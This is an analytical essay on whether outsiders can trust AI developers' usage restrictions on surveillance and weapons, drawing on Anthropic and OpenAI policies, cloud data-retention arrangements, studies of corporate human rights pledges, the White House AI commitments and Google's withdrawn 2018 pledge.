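# Making AI developers' stated use restrictions credible to outsiders

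## What outsiders need to know before they can believe a use restriction

AI developers publish use restrictions, which are rules on what customers may not do with their models. A restriction may apply to everyone or only to named customers. Developers collect their restrictions in a usage policy, which customers accept as part of their contract. A few restrictions are red lines, which the developer says it will not waive for any customer. Outsiders can read the policy, but they usually cannot see whether it binds a particular customer, whether the company has granted that customer an exception, or whether anyone has broken it.

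The gap matters most where a forbidden use would harm people who never dealt with the developer, as with mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Companies and their critics have tried or proposed these remedies: contract terms, technical controls, transparency reports, independent audits, clauses in a company's charter, and liability for false statements. Judging any of them requires knowing what information outsiders lack, and examining a single rule, the ban on surveillance, is enough to show this.

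### The rule as published

The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, forbids users to "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent". The ban covers monitoring people's location, biometrics, movements, online activity, communications and associations, as well as analysing previously collected data. Its examples include facial recognition, predictive policing and monitoring in law enforcement investigations. Users also may not build or improve tools for these purposes. The policy allows tracking with consent and aggregated or anonymised analysis. The document tracker ConductAtlas gives 12 November 2026 as the date this version took effect.

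OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later and set different limits. They bar customers from monitoring or profiling individuals' private information without their authorization, building facial recognition databases without consent, and using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. Police and intelligence agencies may use OpenAI's models for their work if OpenAI has reviewed and approved the use. OpenAI's Principles for National Security Partnerships of July 2026, which also matter for these agencies, rule out "mass domestic surveillance". The definition covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring by a government of people within its jurisdiction. A bulk programme that a statute authorises and limits might therefore be acceptable, depending on how OpenAI interprets those two adjectives. Tracking one suspect's phone, which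 Anthropic's general policy forbids, could be acceptable too.

### From the policy to the end user

Suppose a software firm uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts models from several developers. The firm builds a case-management program with it and sells the program to police departments. A detective uploads eighteen months of phone location records and asks where one woman spends her nights. Anthropic's general policy forbids this, but to believe the restriction is enforced, an outsider would need to know who, if anyone, would find out about the request.

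The software firm has accepted Anthropic's contract, which AWS reproduces in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. AWS runs the service, but Anthropic is the seller. The August 2025 terms incorporate the usage policy and apply it to the customer "and its Users", including the detective. The firm must answer reasonable requests for information about its use, and Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that someone is breaking the policy. These terms are stricter than those Anthropic (2024) set for customers on Google's cloud, who only had to make reasonable efforts to keep their own users within the rules. But the contract makes prompts and answers the customer's confidential information, so Anthropic could not freely publish the detective's query even if it found it.

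Anthropic would probably not find a query that broke its surveillance rule if the customer used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic has no access to inputs or outputs on either platform, except for models that it designates as "covered". Claude Opus 4.8 is not covered, and according to AWS's *Data retention* documentation, AWS keeps the data and Anthropic does not receive it. If a model permits zero retention and the customer chooses it, AWS stores nothing. AWS may therefore hold a copy of the query, but it polices Bedrock under its own acceptable use policy.

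Covered models are the exception. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on every platform, arguing that some attacks become visible only across many requests. According to AWS's documentation, the data goes to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) states that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS, and that Anthropic's staff can read retained conversations only through a controlled and logged path, for example after an automated flag. These accounts of where the data is kept do not match, and an outsider has no way to check which is right.

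Customers objected. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quoted a German practitioner who called the requirement "a deal breaker", and a healthcare user who could not lawfully share patient data without a further agreement. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that the company announced a replacement on 1 September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a plan that lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems scan the logs for serious misuse and send any flags to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. The examples of misuse are offensive cyber work, biological weapons capabilities and stolen credentials, and do not include surveillance. If a scan did flag the detective's query, the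 alert would go to the firm that sells the police the tool. Alerting the customer is sensible when an intruder has stolen a password, but it is close to useless if the customer is breaking the rule on purpose.

The software firm can see what its own product sends, unless it designed the product to prevent this. But its income comes from the police departments it would have to report. The detective may not know that Claude is involved. Anthropic requires consumer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but not to name the model or its developer. The woman whose phone records are on the screen has no contract with anyone in the chain, gets no notice, and can't tell from published usage policies which one applies to her.

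Reading the prompt would not always help either, because the ban depends on consent, and a table of coordinates and times looks much the same whether it comes from a suspect's phone or from a delivery driver who agreed to tracking. AWS also acknowledges on its public sector blog that safety filters cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate business need, giving law enforcement analysts reviewing threats as one example.

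### Four questions to put to any restriction

The detective's query raises four questions, and they apply to every other case:

1. Does the rule bind the company and this customer?
2. Can the company change or waive it without outsiders knowing?
3. Can anyone detect a breach?
4. What happens after one?

Outsiders need to know whom a use restriction binds, because the published text is only a default. Anthropic reserves the right to "tailor use restrictions" in contracts with certain government customers when it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes earlier exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. OpenAI also grants exceptions to specific partners case by case. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over two limits in this kind of customer-specific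 arrangement. For US government buyers who order through the reseller Carahsoft, Anthropic's terms attach the documents in effect on the day the order starts, so an agency may be working under an older policy than the one on the website. Usage policies also mostly list the duties of users rather than those of the company. Anthropic writes that it "may" warn, throttle, suspend or terminate a violator, which does not oblige it to act.

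Changes to the public text are fairly easy to notice. Anthropic offers email alerts, and OpenAI keeps a changelog with fourteen entries since February 2021, though the entries vary in how much they disclose. The one for January 2024 records only that the policies became clearer and more service-specific, so a reader who wants to know which prohibitions were added or removed must compare the two versions. Waivers are harder to notice because neither company promises in its policy to publish them. OpenAI has made its principles for national security customers public and plans to build up a body of "case law" from its decisions on those customers, but it commits to sharing these precedents only "with the company".

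Detecting a violation depends on who holds the logs and whether they have a reason to look. OpenAI acknowledges that in highly sensitive government settings its visibility "may appropriately be limited". Outsiders may also be unable to read the full contract. When OpenAI signed with the Pentagon in 2026, The Intercept (2026) noted that the company had released only snippets of the language, which left its claims about the deal unverifiable.

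What happens after a breach is the hardest thing to learn from public documents. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Anthropic does not break down the total by the rule broken, so outsiders cannot tell how many bans were for surveillance. The nearly eightfold rise could reflect stricter enforcement, more abuse or more users. The Bedrock contract, to which the woman in the example is not a party, gives a business customer in material breach 30 days to fix the problem before termination, though Anthropic can suspend access sooner.

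### How much a promise should change an outsider's mind

Outsiders who cannot check a rule directly have to judge the company that made it. How much does the promise itself tell them?

Suppose that 100 of 200 developers sincerely intend to keep their models from being used for surveillance and the other 100 do not care. Publishing a ban takes almost no effort and pleases customers, so 95 of the sincere developers publish one, as do 90 of the others. Of the 185 developers with a published ban, 95 are sincere, so seeing a ban raises the chance that a developer is sincere from 50 percent to only 51. The size of that change depends on the ratio between the two rates, 95 to 90, which is close to one when nearly everyone publishes a ban. The absence of a ban is stronger evidence, because only 5 of the 15 developers without one are sincere, or 33 percent.

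A developer might instead do something that costs it money, such as turning down a large contract because the buyer will not accept the ban. Suppose 60 of the sincere developers would do this, along with 10 of the indifferent ones, perhaps for the publicity. Of the 70 that turn down the contract, 60 are sincere, so the outsider's belief that such a developer is sincere rises from 50 percent to 86 percent. This is called a costly signal, an act that is evidence of sincerity because most insincere companies would not accept the loss. The result also depends on the outsider's initial belief. A sceptic who starts at 20 percent moves to 21 percent after the promise alone and to 60 percent after the costly act.

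All these figures are invented, and in real cases the argument is usually about the second rate, the share of indifferent companies that would have done the same thing for some other reason. Anthropic's retention rule of June 2026 is a useful example. It annoyed paying customers, and Anthropic announced its replacement within three months, which suggests that the rule was a real burden on the company. A developer indifferent to misuse would have had little reason to impose it. Someone who suspects that developers profit from holding customer data would put the second rate much higher, although Anthropic denies training on enterprise data without permission. Either way, the rule was evidence about cyber and biological misuse, which it was designed to address, but only weak evidence about surveillance.

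A credible commitment is a promise that outsiders have reason to believe because breaking it would be hard, visible or costly. It can restrain even a company that never intended to keep it. The expected penalty for a breach is the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss if discovered. If a forbidden contract would earn a developer $100 million and the chance of discovery is 5 percent, that loss must exceed $2 billion to make the breach unprofitable on average. If the chance is 50 percent, the loss only has to exceed $200 million. A mild penalty for conduct that everyone can see may therefore deter more than a severe penalty in a contract that nobody can inspect.

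### Sincerity and compliance

Sincerity means the company intends its rule to hold, and compliance means the forbidden use does not happen. People tend to confuse the two in public argument, but a company can have one without the other. In the Bedrock example, Anthropic might be entirely sincere about surveillance and still have no idea what the detective typed. A cynical developer may have a spotless record because no customer ever wanted the forbidden use.

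Continuing the invented example, suppose the costly signal has left an outsider 86 percent confident that the developer is sincere. Suppose also that a sincere developer with few logs stops 30 percent of forbidden uses, and an indifferent one stops 5 percent. The outsider should then expect the developer to stop about 26 percent of them. If better monitoring let a sincere developer stop 90 percent, that figure would rise to 78 percent, even if nobody's opinion of the developer's motives changed.

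### Who the outsiders are

Outsiders have very different levels of access. Even a developer's employees can be outsiders if a small team negotiated a contract they haven't seen.

| Outsider | Could check | Usually cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Their own contract, data settings and logs | Exceptions for other customers |
| Employees | Exceptions and enforcement decisions that pass through their work | Classified or closely held projects; confidentiality duties also limit what they may repeat |
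| Investors | Financial filings, and answers from management that carry legal risk if false | Individual contracts and prompts |
| Regulators | Whatever documents and logs they have the power to demand | Matters outside their remit, and anything that nobody recorded |
| People who may be surveilled or targeted | The published policy, and sometimes court disclosure if a prosecutor uses the results | Whether anyone used a model on them, and whose |

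The people in the last row have the most at stake and the least information. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which most corporate human rights policies cite, focus heavily on people in this position. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the 31 principles in 2011. They assign states a duty to protect human rights and companies a responsibility to respect them, and they call for access to remedy when someone suffers harm. Under the principles, a company should adopt a public policy commitment approved at its most senior level, look for harms its business may cause, act on what it finds, track the results and report on them. Its responsibility extends to harms directly linked to its products through business relationships, even if it did not contribute to them, so the developer remains responsible when a reseller and a software firm stand between it and the detective.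 Its reports should give outsiders enough information to judge whether its response was adequate, and a total of banned accounts alone does not. The principles are not a treaty, and no tribunal enforces them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current usage policies both use the phrase "human rights", but neither mentions the Guiding Principles.

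## What studies find about whether public commitments change company conduct

Companies in older industries have published human rights commitments for more than two decades, so researchers have enough cases to compare companies that commit with those that don't. Companies that commit are more likely to answer their critics and set up complaint channels. But in studies that count abuses or legal violations, commitments are associated with better conduct only under narrow conditions, and sometimes with worse conduct. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what researchers chose to count.

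### Replies and procedures

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit, collects reports of corporate abuse from campaign groups and journalists. Before posting a report, it asks the accused company to respond, then publishes the response or notes that none came. Kamminga's *Company Responses to Human Rights Reports* (2015) analysed 1,877 of these requests, made between 2005 and January 2014. Companies answered 1,317 of them, or 70 percent. The UN Global Compact is a voluntary scheme built on ten principles covering human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Its members answered 88 percent of the 386 requests they received. The totals imply that other companies answered about 66 percent of theirs.

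Joining the Compact may not have caused the 22-point gap, because a company that worries about its critics is probably more likely both to join and to reply. Thrall's *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints* uses more years of data from the same database, but covers only the world's 2,000 largest listed companies, which had received 1,515 requests. Thrall controlled for company size, earlier complaints and how far governments repress campaign groups. The most conservative estimate was that members are 14.6 percentage points more likely to reply, with a margin of error from 5.2 to 24.0. In complaints that named at least four companies, members also replied more often than non-members accused in the same complaint.

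The commitment has this effect even though nobody enforces it, since the UN can't check what Compact members report about themselves. Thrall attributes this to the UN's name, which makes a public reply less risky because the company can present the alleged abuse as a lapse from an otherwise good record. Replying does carry a risk. When the Korean trading company Posco Daewoo answered a small campaign group's complaint about Uzbek cotton picked by forced labour, it admitted using the cotton and described its efforts against forced labour. About two weeks later, its shares were at their lowest in several months.

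Still, a company can reply to every complaint without changing its conduct. Kamminga warns that the figures do not measure respect for human rights, and that public relations departments may learn to send empty answers. Fewer than 1 percent of the replies acknowledged any responsibility to respect human rights. The Compact's expulsions suggest that such a scheme can police reporting more easily than conduct. By the time Kamminga wrote, it had expelled 5,443 participants for failing to file progress reports and delisted only two under its procedure for allegations of serious abuse.

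Technology companies received 5 percent of the requests in Kamminga's data up to 2008 and 16 percent up to 2014. Many of the complaints concerned working conditions at electronics suppliers. Others concerned companies that helped governments restrict internet access, a problem similar to a customer misusing an AI model. The sector answered 68 percent of requests, but response rates varied widely between companies. Microsoft answered 9 of its 12 requests and Apple answered 4 of 12. Huawei answered 1 of 3, despite being a Compact member.

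In *Do Corporate Human Rights Commitments Drive Real Impact?*, Cosa (2025) studied 1,728 of the world's most influential companies, which the World Benchmarking Alliance had assessed in 2024. In correlation and regression analyses, companies with public human rights commitments performed better on social measures. The improvement came mainly through grievance mechanisms (channels for complaints from workers or local residents) and procedures for consulting the people a company affects. The link was stronger in Europe, Central Asia, East Asia and the Pacific, which Cosa attributes to local regulation and culture. It was also stronger in clothing and food production, where companies face more scrutiny. Companies with a higher return on assets also had better grievance mechanisms.

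The main weakness is that one round of assessments can't show whether the commitment or the improvement came first. A company may publish a commitment and open a complaints line because it is profitable and well run, in which case the commitment didn't cause the improvement. A complaints line also counts as an improvement even if it hasn't resolved any complaints.

### Violations and abuses

A study based on regulators' records reached a harsher conclusion. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, a lobbying group of American chief executives, published a statement in which the heads of 181 companies promised to deliver value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. To test this promise, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared the 141 publicly traded signatories that had complete data with 3,961 other companies,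 weighted so that together they resembled the signatories in size, profitability, growth, debt and other financial features. They measured conduct mainly with Violation Tracker, a database of federal penalties above $5,000, most of them for breaches of workplace safety, employment or environmental law.

The comparison separates the kind of company that signs from the effect of signing. In simplified form, the model is:

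violation = β₁ × signatory + β₂ × (signatory × after signing) + controls

Here β₁ is the standing gap between signatories and their peers in the likelihood of a violation, and β₂ is any change in that gap after the statement. If signatories' conduct had improved relative to their peers' after signing, β₂ would be negative, but there was no statistically significant change. The standing gap was 21.2 percentage points, with signatories more likely than their peers to have committed a violation in a given year. For labour violations alone the gap was 14.3 points, and for environmental ones 10.8. Since about 54 percent of all company-years in the weighted sample included a violation, the overall gap is roughly the difference between 65 percent and 44 percent.

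Signatories did not improve on carbon emissions or corporate governance either. Their financial results were no better than their peers', so they were not sacrificing other groups to benefit shareholders. They spent more on lobbying and received more government subsidies. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that some may have signed to distract regulators, though the researchers could not test this.

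The lack of improvement should be interpreted cautiously. The main comparison is between 2018 and 2020, a short period that ends in a pandemic. Comparing 2017–18 with 2020–21 gave the same result, but slow reforms could take longer to show. Penalties also depend on where inspectors look, and companies with many sites give them more to find. Matching companies by size reduces this problem but may not remove it. Penalties are also a poor measure of severity, since the median fine for a workplace safety violation is under $10,000. In addition, the statement set no target that a company could miss. Columbia Business School, where Rajgopal teaches, said the practical problem was that no mechanism existed to enforce such pledges.

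A study of the oil and gas industry by Annie Snelson-Powell, Tricia Olsen, Kathleen Rehbein and Michelle Westermann-Behaylo found more encouraging results, although it examined far worse harm. They matched ratings of companies' human rights policies with a database of reported killings, torture, illegal detention and similar abuses in developing countries. The University of Bath's announcement of the study mentions more than 130 companies, but the final sample had 121, observed between 2010 and 2013. Of the 397 company-years in the data, 67 included at least one abuse.

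Under the ratings, a strong policy commits the company to protecting human rights, covers contractors in countries with frequent abuses, requires regular reporting on how the company carries it out, and requires the company to check the record of public security forces before hiring them to guard its sites. A weak policy lacks these elements.

Merely having a policy did not help, and companies that had had one for longer were about 8 percent more likely to be involved in an abuse. The pattern reversed when the policy was both long-standing and strong. The study also examined "preparedness", an index of eight measures that includes community consultation, local development programmes, executive pay tied to social targets, and membership of international schemes. Almost none of these helped separately. Global Compact membership made no difference, and supporters of a transparency scheme for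 extractive companies had a worse record than others. The exception was board-level responsibility for social and environmental issues, which cut the likelihood of abuse by about 13 percent. High preparedness combined with a long-standing policy cut it by about 14 percent, but preparedness considered without regard to policy was associated with more abuse.

The odd results probably reflect which companies adopt policies more than what the policies do. An oil company working in dangerous places has more reason to write a human rights policy, to write it early and to join every available scheme. The researchers controlled for the average risk of the countries where each company operated, but conditions at two sites in the same country can differ greatly. Companies that consult local people may also hear about, and become known for, abuses that others keep quiet. The favorable results call for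 caution too, because they depend on particular combinations of variables in a sample with only 67 bad company-years. They would be much more convincing if someone reproduced them in another industry.

### Decoupling

Management researchers use the word "decoupling" for a gap between a company's policies and its actions, or between its actions and their results. The Business Roundtable statement looks like the first kind. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite earlier research that found nearly all the chief executives signed without seeking their boards' approval. A chief executive who planned to change how the company treated its workers would normally have to tell the board.

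A company can also carry out its policy faithfully without achieving the policy's purpose. The oil and gas researchers give the example of a supplier that obeys a ban on child labour by dismissing the children, whose families become poorer without the wages. An inspector who checked only whether the supplier employed children would find full compliance. The researchers think this failure matters more now that outsiders examine whether companies implement their policies, because a company under pressure can choose commitments that are easy to implement and then truthfully report that it has met them.

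A use restriction can fail because the developer doesn't enforce it or because customers evade enforcement. A developer might ban surveillance but never look for it, or run a filter exactly as designed while customers get past it by describing a suspect's movements as delivery data.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measure different things and take their evidence from different people.

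| Evidence | What counts as good conduct | Who supplies the record | Companies with the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamminga; Thrall | A public reply to an allegation | The company | Reply more often |
| Cosa | Complaint channels, consultation | A benchmarking organisation | Score higher |
| Raghunandan and Rajgopal | No federal penalty | Regulators | Do worse, with no change after signing |
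| Oil and gas study | No reported killing, torture or similar abuse | Journalists and campaign groups | Do better only if the policy is old and also strong or backed by preparedness |

Studies of the same companies can reach opposite conclusions depending on the source of their data. Commercial agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters for investors scored the Business Roundtable signatories above their peers, but the signatories had a worse record of federal penalties. In a separate study of socially responsible investment funds, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022) found that such ratings rise with the amount a company voluntarily discloses, but are not correlated with its compliance record or carbon emissions. A study that relies on company documents will therefore tend to favour companies that produce a lot of them.

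Results also depend on how much control a company has over the conduct being measured. A head office can decide to answer a letter today, but stopping abuse at a contractor's site on another continent may take years of work by people it doesn't employ. Thrall makes this point about earlier research on the Global Compact, which found that members wrote more human rights policies and sustainability reports but found little sign of better results in supply chains. Writing a policy is too easy to prove much, but a lack of quick improvement among thousands of suppliers is also weak evidence that a commitment had no effect, because even a determined company might fail to bring it about.

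A simple comparison of signatories with other companies makes commitments look more effective than they are if responsible companies are more likely to sign, and useless or harmful if companies with bad records or dangerous operations are more likely to sign. Both kinds of selection seem to be present in these studies. Thrall's comparison within the same complaint and the before-and-after test of the Business Roundtable signatories are the most useful designs here because they try to account for this selection. They point to an effect on replies but none on violations within two years.

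### The White House commitments

The closest test on AI companies concerns eight voluntary commitments that the White House secured in July 2023 from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model), reward outsiders who report flaws, help people identify AI-generated content, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. None of the eight commitments forbids customers to use a model for surveillance or weapons.

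Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the wording of these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 percent of them. The whole team settled the disagreements, many of which arose from vague wording such as "advance privacy".

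The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7, and Apple came last with 13.3. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for this as both 17 and 22.9 percent, because it sometimes counts the data analytics company Palantir as scoring zero and sometimes as scoring full marks. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws had the next-lowest average, 34.4 percent, and eight companies scored nothing there. The highest average, 92.2 percent, was for identifying AI-generated content, but companies that made no audio or image models received those points automatically.

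Two indicators are especially relevant to use restrictions. Fifteen of the 16 companies earned the point for reporting inappropriate uses of their models, which a company could do by publishing a list of prohibited uses, as Adobe did in its user guidelines. Only Google and the startup Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, the staff who usually deal with misuse. To earn it, a company had to identify the team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

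That finding is about disclosure, and the other companies may well have capable teams that they don't describe. Except for public reporting, the commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done, and companies have sensible reasons to keep some security measures secret. Awarded points can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undercut it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

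The study also has no baseline scores from before the companies made their promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. The first group of signatories averaged 69 percent, and the second group averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, a good part of the score reflects things the companies would have done anyway, and the study can't measure how much.

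### After the scoring ended

Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken, and recommended that other companies do the same. Companies can change such pages quickly. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that the watchdog group The Midas Project had found that Anthropic had deleted its 2023 White House commitments from its website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company still intended to honour them. Outsiders could easily spot the deletion, but they could not tell from it whether Anthropic's conduct had changed.

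Later assessments have been fairly critical. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the main developers. Cumming (2025) announced the results for eight companies that December in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, whose title gives the conclusion. By the following summer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic ranked first overall, with a C+.

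A commitment to pause requires no sacrifice until the developer reaches the point where it would have to stop, and then it may require a large one. The newsletter *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* (2026) described the argument that a developer that kept its commitments would fall behind its rivals and do little to reduce the overall risk. It also pointed out that each company that weakens its commitments speeds up development and gives the others a reason to weaken theirs further. A developer that turns away a military customer may face a similar argument if a competitor is ready to take the contract.

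Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. But the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. The index described stated commitments as "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The highest grade for information sharing was a B+, and the highest for existential safety, meaning preparation for catastrophic risks from AI itself, was a D+. These grades are the judgements of a panel chosen by an organisation with strong views on AI policy, so they deserve less weight than a count of violations would, though no such count exists for most of what the panel assessed.

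### From suppliers to customers

The evidence suggests that companies that make human rights commitments do more of the visible things they can do by themselves, such as answering complaints or setting up procedures. A commitment alone is not enough reason to expect less harm. The encouraging cases involve detailed policies that cover contractors and have been in force for years, or long-standing policies backed by wider work across the company, but this finding comes largely from one study of one industry. Broad statements with no target or enforcement are the least reliable commitments and the easiest to make.

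None of these studies tests a rule about what customers may do with a product, so applying them to AI developers requires care. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has one advantage over oil companies, because it can refuse a forbidden request or close the account. Enforcing the rule may therefore be closer to answering a letter than to supervising guards at a distant oil field. This advantage is smaller when another company hosts the model. Anthropic doesn't see the prompts sent to most Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, so it is more like a clothing brand that has never visited the factory.

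A clothing brand pays its suppliers and can threaten to take its orders elsewhere. An AI developer instead gets its revenue from the customer it is supposed to police, and may lose that revenue if it enforces the rule. The results from supply chains may well therefore overstate how well use restrictions work, particularly when the customer is a government with a large budget.

The biggest difference is probably that breaches of AI use restrictions are harder to detect. The oil and gas researchers could count killings and detentions because survivors, relatives and journalists had reported them. Raghunandan and Rajgopal could count violations because federal inspectors had visited workplaces and imposed fines. If a detective runs someone's phone records through an AI model, that person will usually never find out, and outsiders have no equivalent of Violation Tracker for breaches of usage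 policies. Researchers conducting a large study of use restrictions today would have to score developers mainly on what they publish, and 15 of the 16 White House signatories already pass on that measure. For now, better evidence has to come from individual cases in which a developer gave up a restriction or someone discovered a forbidden use, and outsiders could see what the company did next.

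## How Google made and withdrew its pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms lasted from June 2018 to February 2025. No law required it, and Google could drop it at any time. Outsiders can partly check how the pledge affected Google's choices, because they know something about the contracts it refused and accepted before, during and after those years.

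### The protest over Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google was a contractor. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the analysis as part of the military's targeting work. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the next month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. It made its pledge only days later, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, so the protest, rather than the pledge, ended Google's part in Maven.

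Pichai's post set out seven objectives and then four kinds of application that Google would not "design or deploy". He called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions. He also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", but set no procedure for changing the principles and named nobody outside the company to judge whether Google had followed them.

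The wording was open to interpretation. The weapons ban applied only where the "principal purpose or implementation" of a technology was to injure people or directly help someone do so. Software that sorts drone footage arguably has a different principal purpose, even if an officer uses the results to pick a target. Google told The Verge at the time that it probably would not have joined Maven had the principles existed, but nobody could have worked that out from the text. Google also said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

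### Contracts under the pledge

The clearest sign that the AI Principles affected Google's decisions came in October 2018, when the company withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked government certifications for parts of the job. This weakens the evidence, because a company gives up little by leaving a competition it is unlikely to win. In December 2022, with the same principles in force, Google accepted a share of JEDI's successor, which was worth up to $9 billion in total and split among four companies.

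Project Nimbus is a harder case for the pledge. In 2021 the Israeli government chose Google and Amazon to supply cloud computing, including AI tools, under a contract worth about $1.2 billion. Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence, and that Google's usual terms of service apply. In October 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, drawing on leaked documents, reported that the contract forbids both companies from cutting off or restricting Israel's use, even if that use breaks their terms of service. Israeli officials reportedly wanted to prevent the kind of cutoff that Microsoft later imposed on an Israeli military unit.

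If that report is right, Google had published a restriction and signed away its main means of enforcing it against one customer. The clause didn't strictly contradict the pledge, because the pledge limited what Google itself would design or deploy and did not mention what a customer might do with a general cloud service. But someone who read only the principles would have had no reason to suspect such a clause.

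### The deletion

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) cites an Internet Archive copy showing that the list was still there on 30 January. Google's *AI Principles* now have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Some of the old content remains in a weaker form.

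| Subject | 2018 commitment | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None whose principal purpose is to injure people | No equivalent |
| Surveillance | None "violating internationally accepted norms" | No equivalent |
| Overall harm | No harmful technologies; where there is a material risk, proceed only if benefits "substantially outweigh" it | Develop where likely benefits "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks |
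| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | "Appropriate" oversight, due diligence and feedback to align with those principles |

The last row shows the change best. Under the old text, a critic could point to a product and argue that Google should not have built it, but now the critic has to show that Google's oversight was not "appropriate", which usually takes internal records.

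Google announced the revision in a post, *Responsible AI*, by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of its main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They argued that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also cited global competition for AI leadership and wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security.

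These are real reasons to rewrite the weapons clause, which suits a custom project like Maven better than a model that millions of people use for many purposes. They explain much less about why Google dropped the surveillance clause, since a general-purpose model can be used for surveillance that violates international norms as easily as a specialised one, and probably more cheaply. Hassabis and Manyika did not discuss either deletion. Three U.S. senators complained about this in a letter to Pichai that month, and asked whether Google would consult workers, experts and affected communities before starting work that conflicted with the 2018 text.

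Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, objected in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis had announced the changes himself. The most charitable reading is that Hassabis meant the principle of weighing benefits against risks, which survived, though that would do little to reassure an outsider who had relied on the ban.

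### The agreement for classified networks

Five months after the deletion, the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites contract papers showing that Google agreed to advise on military AI strategy and brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Google began supplying AI agents for the Pentagon's unclassified networks and was already discussing their use on classified ones.

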